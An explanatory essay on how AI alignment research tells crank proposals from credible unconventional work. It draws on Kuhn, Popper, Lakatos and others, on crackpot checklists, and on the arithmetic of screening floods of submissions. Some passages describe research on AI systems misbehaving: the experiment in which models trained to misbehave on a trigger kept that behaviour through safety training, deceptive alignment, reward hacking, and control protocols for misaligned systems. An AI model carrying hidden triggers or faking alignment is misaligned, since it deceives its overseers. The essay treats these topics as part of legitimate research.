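# How AI alignment research separates fringe proposals from credible new work

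## What it means for alignment research to lack a paradigm

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is young. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligent machine could cause human extinction, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that recast the worry as five technical problems. One was reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job its designers intended. Alignment researchers now publish at conferences, on preprint servers (sites that host papers before peer review) and on internet forums such as LessWrong, but they have no agreed methods or common measure of success. Many of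 them call the field *preparadigmatic*, meaning that its researchers do not yet share problems, methods and standards for good work. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. The lack of a paradigm matters most to the people who decide which proposals to publish or fund, because they have no settled standard for judging unusual ones.

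A research agenda is a programme of work based on one view of what the problem is and how to attack it. Arb Research's catalogue of alignment work active in 2025 shows that the main agendas start from different problems. In iterative alignment, which post-training teams at most large laboratories work on, researchers adjust a large language model (LLM, an AI system that writes text) by optimising its outputs. They assume, among other things, that progress will be smooth and that a model would find it hard to deceive people on its first attempt. Researchers in AI control instead plan for the possibility that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively working against safety measures, and they design protocols for getting useful work out of them anyway. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a network so that they can predict what it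 will do in new situations. Others think all of this work is premature. In *The Plan*, the independent researcher John Wentworth argues that nobody yet knows which questions about agency and alignment are the most important to ask.

The same result can be progress to one group and irrelevant to another. A technique that lowers the average rate of bad behaviour serves the goal of iterative alignment but does little for a control researcher, who has to plan for the worst case. The disagreement has persisted. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, was more guarded. The same article quoted him as saying that the field was still doing alignment "on easy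 mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

### Kuhn's account of a field before its paradigm

Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean, first of all, a concrete scientific achievement that is striking enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Researchers who share a paradigm can take the foundations for granted and spend their time on detail, which Kuhn called normal science.

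Kuhn's first example of a field without a paradigm is optics before Newton. From antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of light was generally accepted. One school thought light was particles given off by bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it as an interaction between the medium and something the eye sent out. Each school focused on the phenomena its theory explained best, and either added ad hoc explanations for the rest or left them for later. Every writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments to cite. In their books, these writers argued with other schools as much as they examined nature.

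Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists and that their schools did not differ through any failure of method, so a check on method would have passed all of them. No one could have sorted them by the facts either. Without a paradigm, he wrote, all the facts that could bear on a subject are likely to seem equally relevant, and collecting them becomes a nearly random activity. Natural histories of heat in the manner of Francis Bacon listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff, drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again, because their writers thought the bounce was mechanical. It was electrical repulsion, but a reviewer of the time who cut it from a manuscript as irrelevant would have been following the best opinion available.

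The study of electricity also shows how the stage ends. Some electricians thought of electricity as a fluid, and a few of them tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to make his theory the common one, even though the theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. After that, the arguments over fundamentals largely stopped, and the profession ignored those who kept to the older views. Jean-Antoine Nollet had been the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, but Franklin recorded that Nollet "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil.

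### Whether the label fits

Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, quoted Kuhn's passage on optics and said that it very much applies to alignment. He concluded that researchers without shared frames must spend a lot of effort explaining their own frames, tools, agenda and strategy, including the intuitions behind them. He argued that the field needs this discussion to move towards a paradigm, and that it is also how researchers get paid and get useful replies.

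Critics within the field think this misreads Kuhn. On his account, a paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that practitioners already recognise as acute, and solving them better than its competitors do, rather than by argument. Newcomers, on this view, should consult other schools chiefly to learn which problems they consider important, then solve one using whatever approach they favour. This seems right as a reading of Kuhn. In optics, books that argued with other schools were a symptom of lacking a paradigm, and electricity gained its paradigm through a theory that explained the Leyden jar. But every electrician could see that the jar needed explaining, whereas alignment researchers disagree about which problems are acute. They therefore have to explain at some length why a problem matters before any result could impress the whole field.

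The critics also doubt that Kuhn's theory is a good guide. Its support comes from the case studies in his own book, and they want someone to define "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to test the theory against the history of science since the 1960s. They add that alignment aims to make a particular thing, a superintelligent system that is good for humanity, so its researchers agree on ends and are confused about means. That would make it more like a large engineering project, such as the Apollo programme. This argument has some merit, but researchers agree less on ends than it suggests. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, observes that researchers often do not specify what they mean by human values.

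In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung questions the label "preparadigmatic" on narrow grounds. He sets aside alignment work that proceeds by mathematics or conceptual argument, and claims only that "at least some strands" of the empirical work are unified and distinctive enough for philosophers of science to study usefully. He points out that researchers in those strands test a recognisable set of techniques, make general causal claims about them and build on one another's results. He grants that the field has no general consensus about methods, concepts and foundational assumptions, which is most of what people mean when they call it preparadigmatic.

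Interpretability researchers disagree about whether their own subfield has a paradigm. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* (Tan, 2024) likens its experiments to the near-random fact-gathering Kuhn described. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that the subfield inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience, including the idea that networks represent things, the practice of finding the inputs that most excite a given neuron, and even the kind of finding that counts as a contribution. For example, neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in the brain, and interpretability researchers later reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network. Sharkey thinks the subfield is now in what Kuhn called a crisis, with anomalies accumulating that its current methods cannot resolve. He concedes that the answer depends on which parent field one picks, and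 that interpretability could validly count as preparadigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning.

Alignment research only partly lacks a paradigm. Some subfields have working standards, though possibly bad ones, but there is no common standard for comparing research agendas. The forum essay *Disagreements about Alignment* gives a reason to expect that lack to last. In most sciences, rival theories eventually predict different results for a feasible experiment, but rival alignment agendas often differ only in their predictions about systems more capable than any researchers can test today. Optimists think evidence from present systems carries over to more capable ones, pessimists think it may be uninformative about them, and that evidence cannot settle which of them is right.

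### Experiment, proof and argument

For someone judging a proposal, it is more useful to ask how anyone could check it than whether the field has a paradigm. In an essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research into three categories by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" domains, they use a clear metric, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Alignment has a few of these metrics, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users. Normal science relies on experiments and on formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about a claim, and no later result shows who was right.

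In one experiment that Dung describes, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave if and only if the prompt contained a particular trigger, then applied the standard techniques for making models safe. Sometimes the hidden behaviour survived all of them. A reviewer who finds the scenario far-fetched can still inspect the set-up, and a rival laboratory can train its own model to check the result.

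Readers need even less trust in the author to assess a proof. Alex Turner and others have proved theorems showing that, in certain idealised settings, agents tend to seek power. A mathematician who dislikes the whole line of work can follow the steps and say whether the theorem holds. But the proof doesn't show whether the setting resembles the real world. *Disagreements about Alignment* points out that theorems about an idealised environment may not apply to real systems, or may hold "most of the time" in a sense of "most" that does not match reality. Experiments have the same limit, since someone must still judge what a model with a planted trigger implies about models without one. Readers can check either kind of result without first judging its relevance.

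Deceptive alignment is the idea that a system might behave well in training in order to keep aims that its trainers would otherwise correct. When Hubinger and others set it out in 2019, no model was capable enough to test it on, so readers could only weigh the reasoning. If two careful readers disagreed, they had no evidence to settle the question. Later models made parts of the idea testable, as Carlsmith notes. The 2024 experiment provides evidence on whether safety training removes hidden misbehaviour that is already there, but leaves open whether ordinary training would produce it.

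Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, citing persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics. Accepting only testable work, which an editor or funder might consider safer, would have excluded deceptive alignment in 2019. It would also exclude work that Carlsmith expects the field to need before anyone can build a safe superintelligence, and it would add to a bias that some insiders already complain about. According to *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, the most important problems tend to be "illegible", or hard to explain to others, and so are less likely to attract money and collaborators.

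Even when a claim can be checked, it may not have been. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie read a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence, since one person read only ten papers, and by his confidence interval the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28 per cent. Navaie also describes a problem that better habits would not solve. Alignment researchers often need to show that a system will never do some harmful thing, but while a finite set of tests can reveal a failure, it cannot prove that none exists.

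### Fringe, wrong, crank and credible

People use several words for proposals they distrust, and these words mean different things. A *fringe proposal* is far from what most workers in the field accept, whether or not it is any good. A proposal can become fringe because the field's views change. Nollet's theory went from the centre of the subject to its edge while he was still defending it. A proposal is *wrong* if what it claims about the world is false. *Crank work* is work whose author holds to a claim without testing it or answering known objections. Work is *credible* if the evidence available at the time gives a competent reader good reason to take it seriously, so credible work can still turn out to be wrong.

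The history of optics shows that whether an idea is credible is a separate question from whether it is popular or true. Through the eighteenth century, the accepted view was Newton's, that light consists of material particles, and physicists looked for the pressure that those particles should exert on solid bodies. The theory was credible but wrong. When Thomas Young argued for waves at the start of the nineteenth century, his was a fringe view, but he offered observations of interference that others could repeat, and the wave theory went on to become the textbook view. Physicists now describe light as photons, which have some properties of waves and some of particles. A man who had insisted in 1750 that light was a wave because he had dreamt it, and who ignored every objection, would have been a crank not worth his critics' time, even though he was closer to the truth than they were.

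In a field with a paradigm, it is easy to measure how far a paper is from the consensus, but in alignment the answer depends on whom one asks. A paper that control researchers find routine may look misguided to someone working on the theory of agency. Recognising crank conduct from a written proposal is even harder and requires separate criteria.

### Gates and their two errors

A *gate* is any point where someone decides whether to admit, publish, fund or hire. Gates in alignment include forum moderation, screening at preprint servers, peer review at conferences and journals, fellowship and grant selection, laboratory hiring and prize judging. The people at a gate can make a *false rejection*, turning away work that was worth having, or a *false acceptance*, giving attention or standing to work that did not deserve it. The number of each depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of submissions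 that are worth having.

Applicants worry about being wrongly refused. In the comments under Wentworth's 2021 post, a reader planning to try alignment research asked how many weeks of work it would take to bring the chance of a wrongly refused grant below ten per cent. Wentworth thought the proposed eight weeks too short, suggested twelve to sixteen, and said that writing up the process mattered more than writing up the results. This advice makes sense because evaluators who cannot easily check a result look at how the applicant thinks.

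Deciding which error to try harder to avoid is partly a question of values. Dung applies to alignment the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that researchers who might err in either direction should consider which mistake does more harm when deciding how much evidence to demand. Declaring a system aligned when it is not will often be worse than the reverse, so a claim that a system is aligned should require strong evidence. A speculative proposal that needs only a few months' salary could reasonably be held to a much lower standard.

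People who disagree about the whole alignment problem may still set the same minimum standard for research. In those comments Wentworth described a conversation with Hubinger, who was then evaluating grant applications. They agreed that they would probably rank applications very differently but mostly agree on which were good enough to fund, because each would back a project that made sense on the other's view of alignment. This was a guess that neither had tested on real applications. Wentworth said it also depended on money being abundant. If money became scarce, the cutoff would rise into the range where their rankings differ, and they would disagree about which rejections were mistakes.

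## Criteria for telling crank work from unconventional work

For about a century, philosophers have looked for a rule that separates science from pseudoscience. They call this the demarcation problem. Pseudoscience overlaps with crank work, and both differ from plain bad work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* illustrates the difference with a biochemist. If she runs sloppy experiments on all sorts of subjects, she is doing bad science. If she keeps running sloppy experiments and always interprets them as support for the same theory about a muscle protein, which no other scientist accepts, she is doing pseudoscience. Someone judging an alignment proposal often has only one document by an unknown author, which is a poor guide to whether the author keeps defending a theory in this way. The best-known rules avoid this difficulty by examining the theory itself.

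### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced his rule to Vienna in 1919, where he did social work with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper once told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, though he had never seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to think that the theory could explain anything. On Adler's account, a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one both feel inferior and need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Einstein, by comparison, took a real risk when he predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, because astronomers who found no shift would have refuted his theory of gravitation.

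Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable event could refute it. He added that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, and that rescuing a refuted theory with ad hoc assumptions lowers its scientific status.

Suppose a researcher claims that any superintelligent system trained by present methods will deceive its trainers. Popper's last statements of his rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, make falsifiability purely a matter of logic, so a claim need only contradict a description of something people could conceivably observe. The researcher's claim passes because people could conceivably observe an honest superintelligent system trained by present methods. Much of astrology also passes, since researchers have tested it and thoroughly refuted it, so this reading is little use for screening. If a reviewer instead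 demands a test that someone can run today, the researcher's claim fails, along with most work on systems more capable than present ones. That standard excludes much of what alignment researchers are trying to understand.

Claims about what is possible are especially hard to falsify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, roughly, that a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. No observation could refute this, because failing to find a highly intelligent system with a trivial goal does not show that nobody could build one. Popper would have classed the thesis as metaphysics, but he did not think metaphysics was worthless. He said his falsifiability criterion was not meant to determine when a theory is true or acceptable, and he thought Freud and Adler had made important observations that might one day belong to a testable psychology. A funder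 who rejects a proposal merely because it is unfalsifiable is using the criterion for a purpose Popper did not intend.

The rule is also easy to misapply. In 1976 Popper himself wrote that Darwinism was a metaphysical research programme, not a testable theory. Biologists pointed to the many predictions of natural selection that had survived tests, and he retracted this view in a lecture the next year.

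A further problem with falsifiability is that scientists do not drop a good theory when an observation contradicts it, and they are often right not to. When the orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's mechanics, astronomers kept the mechanics and went on to discover Neptune. Popper knew this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that he thought one counterexample was enough to falsify a theory in logic but never in practice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most people who work on the question now agree that his criterion fails.

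### Research programmes and the people who run them

Imre Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories. On his account, a programme has a hard core that its members refuse to give up. Newton's consisted of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and members change these hypotheses when something goes wrong. Members also share techniques for turning anomalies into solved problems. Every programme faces anomalies at every stage, and Newton's could not properly explain the motion of the moon when he published it.

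A programme is *progressive* if its theories lead people to discover new facts that nobody had imagined or that rival programmes had denied. Edmond Halley, working with Newton's theory, observed a short stretch of a comet's path and correctly predicted that the comet would return in seventy-two years, by which time both men were dead. A programme is *degenerating* if its members invent theories only to accommodate facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers explained the revolution in backward Russia and the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague only after they had happened.

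This criterion suits alignment better than Popper's rule does, because alignment researchers also work in agendas with a core they protect. One agenda's core might be that capable systems tend to acquire aims their trainers did not intend. If a new model behaves well, the agenda's researchers can say that the model is not yet capable enough. That may be an excuse, or it may be a reasonable adjustment, like positing an unseen planet to explain an odd orbit. It is reasonable if they also say at what level of capability and in what setting the bad behaviour should appear, and it then appears there. Hubinger's experiment with planted triggers is not such a success for the idea of deceptive alignment, because the experimenters put the hidden behaviour there themselves. A finding would count if ordinary training produced such behaviour and rival accounts had predicted that it would not.

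Lakatos wrote that critics must treat young programmes leniently, since they may take decades to become progressive. He also wrote that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as the record stays public. A grant committee cannot wait decades, but it can ask applicants to list what their agenda has predicted so far and which predictions failed, and then check the list.

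Paul Thagard, writing about astrology in 1978, added practitioners' behaviour to the criteria. Under his definition, which Bradley Monton quotes in full in *Pseudoscience*, a theory is pseudoscientific if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it has long been less progressive than its rivals and faces many unsolved problems. Second, its practitioners make little attempt to solve those problems, show no concern for comparing it with other theories, and are selective about which confirmations and disconfirmations they consider. A theory can therefore be scientific in one century and pseudoscientific in another.

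Monton objects that under this definition nothing can be pseudoscience unless it has a rival. Thagard accepted that biorhythms, a fad that explained people's ups and downs by their date of birth, didn't count as pseudoscience while nobody had a better theory of such cycles. Monton thinks the evidence against biorhythms, and the way their promoters treated it, were enough to make them pseudoscience. He also imagines a stalled theory that most of its supporters work hard to improve, while a tenth make little effort. If a murderer killed all the hard workers at a conference, the theory would become pseudoscience under the definition, which seems absurd.

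Monton's point about rivals applies to alignment because hardly any agenda there has been around long enough, or has a rival that everyone agrees is doing better, to meet Thagard's condition about progress. By that standard, almost nothing in the field could be pseudoscience, however badly people conducted it. Thagard's questions about conduct are still useful, though they are awkward to apply to an outsider who belongs to no community of practitioners. The philosopher Tom Settle argued in 1971 that institutions make science critical, and that individual scientists need not all be critically minded. If so, a stubborn researcher whose colleagues argue back is in a better position than an equally stubborn one who works alone. A gatekeeper who rejects an outsider without giving reasons withholds that kind of criticism, and so can't see how the outsider would respond to it.

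### Laudan's objection and the replies

In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that philosophers had failed to find a criterion for science, meaning a set of conditions that every science meets and nothing else does, and that they should stop looking. He thought they were unlikely to find one because the activities that people call science are so varied. He recommended dropping words such as "pseudoscience", which he called "hollow phrases" that only express emotion, and asking what evidence there is for each claim.

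Laudan's advice is to examine the evidence for a claim rather than argue about whether to call it pseudoscience. This is mostly good advice for someone who screens submissions. Monton imagines a chemist, Alice, who says she has achieved cold fusion, and a critic, Bob, who calls it pseudoscience. They can argue about what the word means or about whether her evidence supports her claim, and only the second argument is worth having. But Laudan's advice assumes that there is evidence to examine and time to examine it. A moderator with a hundred submissions has to decide which ones deserve an hour's reading, and conceptual research may offer little evidence of the kind Laudan had in mind.

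Massimo Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, replied that Laudan had asked for the wrong kind of definition. Wittgenstein pointed out that no single feature is common to all games, yet people use the word without trouble because games resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Pigliucci thinks science is the same kind of concept. He plots fields on two axes, empirical support and theoretical soundness. Evolutionary biology is high on both. String theory is theoretically strong but is hardly tested against new evidence. Astrology and creationism are low on both axes. He places proto-sciences, including the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in between.

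Conceptual alignment research is probably a proto-science, given its modest theory and thin evidence. *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* (Bárdos and Tuboly, 2025) summarises Mario Bunge's ten-part description of a science, which includes a trained community, a body of theory borrowed from neighbouring fields and a growing stock of well-confirmed knowledge. A field that roughly meets the description is a proto-science, and if it is moving towards meeting it fully, it is an emerging science. Bunge held that proto-science differs from science in degree, while pseudoscience differs in kind. On his approach, it matters whether a field is moving towards the full description, and a reviewer cannot see that in one paper.

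Long lists of criteria have their own problems. Bárdos and Tuboly point out that if a field needed at least seven of Bunge's ten features to qualify, it could do so in 176 different ways. Another philosopher went through 21 published lists and collected 70 separate criteria. Philosophers nevertheless agree almost completely that particular cases such as astrology, homeopathy and creationism are pseudoscience, though they agree on almost nothing about why. Pigliucci uses this agreement to test definitions, since a good one should reproduce most of the verdicts that scientists already share. Alignment researchers share few such verdicts about their own field, so they have little to test a definition against.

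### Who draws the line

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn treated demarcation as a practical problem for scientists. Drawing a boundary, which he called boundary-work, helps them win intellectual authority and careers, deny these to people they call pseudoscientists, and keep politicians out of their research. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn later examined disputes over phrenology, cold fusion and organic farming, among others, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from the rest. The historian Michael Gordin has observed that nobody calls their own work pseudoscience, and that scientists use the word when they feel threatened.

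The people outside the boundary may still be wrong. Chemists who tried and failed to reproduce cold fusion had good reasons to reject it, even if rejecting it also helped their standing. But boundary-work gives gatekeepers a motive to reject good work, and that motive is strongest where nobody can check a result. Some alignment researchers worry that high-status researchers in their own field decide what counts as good research, and that newcomers gain status by doing that kind of research and sharing the beliefs that go with it. Such a loop could preserve a narrow idea of good work for a long time without anyone intending it.

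In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (2017), the sociologists Harry Collins, Andrew Bartlett and Luis Reyes-Galindo tried to describe the fringe of physics without deciding who was right, by comparing how fringe and mainstream physicists think about science and practise it. Fringe physicists have their own journals and meetings, so these do not separate the groups. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call pathological individualism. Every scientist has to balance originality against respect for what colleagues have established, but fringe physicists favour the lone critic so heavily that they do little of the collective work by which a discipline settles questions and moves on.

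By that standard, a field without a paradigm looks a little like a fringe. Many conceptual alignment researchers start from the foundations, as writers on optics did before Newton, but those writers also answered their rivals. A reviewer applying this test to alignment should therefore check whether an author uses, or at least answers, anyone else's work, and should not count a private framework against the author.

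### Checklists, and proofs that check themselves

Working scientists who get letters from strangers need a quicker test. *A Measure for Crackpots*, which Fred Gruenberger published in *Science* in 1964, awards points for qualities such as public verifiability, controlled experiments and open-mindedness. Its best-known successor is the crackpot index, written partly as a joke, that the mathematical physicist John Baez put online in the 1990s. An author starts with a credit of five points and then gets penalty points: one for each statement that is widely agreed to be false, ten for opening with how long the author has worked on the theory, and forty for claiming to be a modern Galileo. The heaviest penalty, fifty points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory that makes no concrete testable predictions.

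Many items in John Baez's Crackpot Index concern vanity and grievance and apply to any field, but others do not. He gives ten points for each new term that an author invents without properly defining it, and researchers in a preparadigmatic field invent terms all the time, often before they can define them well. The fifty-point item, for claiming a revolutionary theory without concrete testable predictions, would apply to an alignment theorist who made large claims in 2019 about systems that did not yet exist.

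Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* in 2008 to help readers decide which papers to skip. Some of his signs are superficial, such as not using TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use, or spending pages on textbook material. Others show whether the author understands the problem. The approach may conflict with a known impossibility result that the paper never mentions, or it may imply something much stronger than the author claims, and perhaps false. His last sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem.

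AI has made several of these signs less informative. Anyone with a language model can produce a neatly typeset paper with a plausible review of earlier work, so superficial signs now catch fewer bad papers. The larger change is that a stranger's claim to have solved a famous problem is no longer almost certainly wrong. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than it counts for 1992 to 2025 combined. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the result came with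 a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

A proof checker such as Lean lets readers accept a mathematical result quickly. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and the program verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A human still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but that is far less work than following the proof. Once the proof passes, the author's degree, employer and manner make no difference. An unchecked claim to have solved a famous problem still deserves suspicion, and an obvious first question for its author is why nobody has run the proof through a checker.

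Proof checkers do not help much with conceptual work. A checker establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises, while alignment researchers mostly disagree about the premises. It could confirm the theorems about power-seeking, but not their relevance to real systems. Readers have to judge that relevance themselves, and when they are unsure or short of time they fall back on the author's reputation. Language models have also made it easy to write fluent conceptual arguments. Unknown alignment theorists therefore have to compete with many more plausible essays, without the new way to gain a hearing that proof checkers give unknown mathematicians.

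### Whether "preparadigmatic" is a shield

Some alignment researchers think that their theorist colleagues have used the field's youth as an excuse for not testing their ideas. These critics charge that much alignment theory is loose philosophising, and that its practitioners protect it from refutation with words like "preparadigmatic" and "deconfusion", which means making muddled concepts clear enough to reason with. The critics also find it suspicious that many of the field's standard ideas make no testable predictions until AI systems are already becoming dangerously powerful.

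Adam Shimi has defended conceptual work against this sort of criticism. He compares alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, one that doctors cannot sample or try drugs on. Scientists usually form a hypothesis and test it, and engineers build something, watch it fail and improve it. Neither method applies directly to systems that do not exist, so researchers can apply experiments on current models to future ones only by analogy. Shimi concludes that researchers should use every way of gaining knowledge they can find and say openly which one they are using.

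Shimi's main examples come from theoretical computer science, where people have learned a good deal from arguments that are neither experiments nor complete solutions. The simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best value under a set of linear constraints, is very slow on its worst inputs but fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by showing that the bad inputs are rare and isolated, so a small random change to one almost always produces an input the algorithm can solve quickly. Shimi thinks the argument that most goals would lead an AI system to seek power has the same structure. In that argument, harmless goals are the rare and isolated cases, and developers who cannot aim precisely will probably miss them. This comparison makes the argument's weak point clear, because a critic can reply that developers do not choose goals at random, or that harmless goals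 are common among those they would actually choose.

He treats the orthogonality thesis as a barrier, like the theorems showing that certain proof techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP, the central open problem about which questions computers can answer efficiently. The thesis rules out the argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would want what people want simply because it understood them. A barrier is useful because it exposes a gap in someone's reasoning, which answers the complaint that no observation could refute the thesis. Reviewers can also use it as a version of Aaronson's sign about known impossibility results. A proposal that relies on intelligence alone to make a system benevolent, and never mentions the thesis, probably comes from someone who has not read much of the field.

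Shimi's defence works for arguments laid out this way, because critics know where to attack. It does not excuse a theorist who cannot say what observation, counterexample or faulty step would count against the theory. The premise that the relevant systems do not exist is also weaker now. AI systems that can settle famous conjectures are much closer to what the early theorists had in mind than anything available when Shimi wrote, so a theorist who still says it is too early for any test should explain why.

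### How much a warning sign is worth

The philosophers, sociologists and scientists disagree about much, but most of them think it matters how people respond to criticism. When critics pointed out that researchers had tested and refuted astrology, Popper answered that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a refutation. Response to criticism is also the core of Thagard's condition about conduct, and Baez adds points for a mistake that an author keeps repeating after careful correction. A reviewer with time for only one question could reasonably ask how the author responded to the best objection so far.

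Asking whether an outsider has ignored objections can give the wrong answer, though it is unclear how often. The outsider may not have responded because nobody sent any objections, or because the ones that came were poor. Some philosophers have proposed giving each criterion a weight and adding up the score, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that nobody seems to have a principled way of setting the weights. That would require knowing how common each sign is among proposals that turned out to be valuable as well as among bad ones, and people who write checklists mostly remember the bad ones. Monton notes that confident people once dismissed the claim that rocks fall from the sky as pseudoscience. A list of warning signs drawn up then might well have included that claim.

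## The arithmetic of screening proposals

When bad proposals greatly outnumber good ones, even a good screen passes mostly bad work. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 10 of 1,000 proposals are valuable, a base rate of 1 per cent. A reader skims them all and passes 80 per cent of the valuable ones and 10 per cent of the rest. That leaves 8 valuable proposals and 99 worthless ones, so the skim has raised the share of valuable proposals from 1 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Anyone who reads all 107 in full will still find about twelve bad proposals for every good one.

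Suppose LLMs multiply the worthless proposals fivefold while the number of valuable ones stays at 10. A reader who skims as before passes 503 proposals, of which only 1.6 per cent are valuable. To keep the reading load at its earlier level, the reader must pass only 2 per cent of the worthless proposals instead of 10. That usually means raising the standard for every proposal, which also rejects some valuable ones. If the reader's first impressions of valuable and worthless proposals follow two bell curves of equal width, about 53 per cent of the valuable proposals meet the stricter standard, or roughly 5 of the 10 instead of 8.

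Screening also takes time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates conference reviewing, allowing six minutes to judge a short summary and two hours for a full review. The table applies those figures to the made-up pile.

| | Original pile | Fivefold flood, same skim | Fivefold flood, stricter skim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable proposals submitted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
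| Worthless proposals submitted | 990 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Valuable proposals that pass | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Worthless proposals that pass | 99 | 495 | 99 |
| Valuable share of those that pass | 7.5% | 1.6% | about 5% |
| Hours of skimming | 100 | 496 | 496 |
| Hours of full reading | 214 | 1,006 | 208 |

A fivefold increase is a guess, but a plausible one. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, though LLMs may not account for all of that growth.

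### Reading and endorsing

A proposal is worth reading when the chance that it is valuable, multiplied by the benefit of finding a valuable one, exceeds the time it takes to read. Suppose a valuable proposal is worth 100 hours of the reader's time and reading takes two. The reader should then read anything with more than a 2 per cent chance of being valuable. In the original pile, proposals that pass the skim have a 7.5 per cent chance, so they are worth reading. After the flood, the chance drops to 1.6 per cent, and a sensible reader would leave all 503 unread, including 8 good ones that are as good as before.

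The stricter skim brings the chance back up to about 5 per cent, so the survivors are again worth reading in full. But the skimming takes 496 hours, and with the full reading the gatekeepers spend 704 hours to find five proposals worth 500 hours. They would do better to read no submissions at all. A stricter skim is not enough to make screening worthwhile, and they need either a quicker first look or fewer submissions.

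Arbuzov and colleagues simulated both remedies for machine-learning conferences. Limits on who may submit did little. The ICLR conference's rule for 2027, which restricts authors who have never published at a major venue, blocked 3.6 per cent of papers and saved about 4 per cent of the hours. The newest authors led 76 per cent of the blocked papers, although the simulation gave them the same spread of ability as everyone else. Screening papers before full review worked better. An AI system turned back unready papers, authors ranked short summaries of one another's work, and only 300 papers in 1,000 got full reviews. This process took a little over half the present hours and accepted 95.5 per cent of the papers ranked between the top 3 and the top 10 per cent, compared with 74 per cent now. However, the simulation assumes that readers can judge a paper as well from a summary as from the full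 text, which is doubtful when a conceptual argument's merit lies in its details. It also treats any preference that all readers share as a measure of quality, so it cannot show whether an unpopular paper would do better.

Alignment researchers may object that 100 hours is far too low a value for an idea that could help prevent a catastrophe. At 10,000 hours, the rule favours reading everything in the flooded pile without skimming it first, which would take one person nearly five years of full-time work. Reviewers with limited time have to weigh each hour against what they could have found by using it elsewhere, and high stakes make those other finds more valuable too.

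Endorsing a proposal, for example by publishing it as sound or recommending that others build on it, needs a different rule. Endorsement makes sense when the chance that the work is good, times the benefit of endorsing good work, exceeds the chance that it is bad, times the harm of endorsing bad work. If the benefit and the harm are equal, the work must be more than 50 per cent likely to be good. If the harm is three times the benefit, it must be more than 75 per cent likely to be good.

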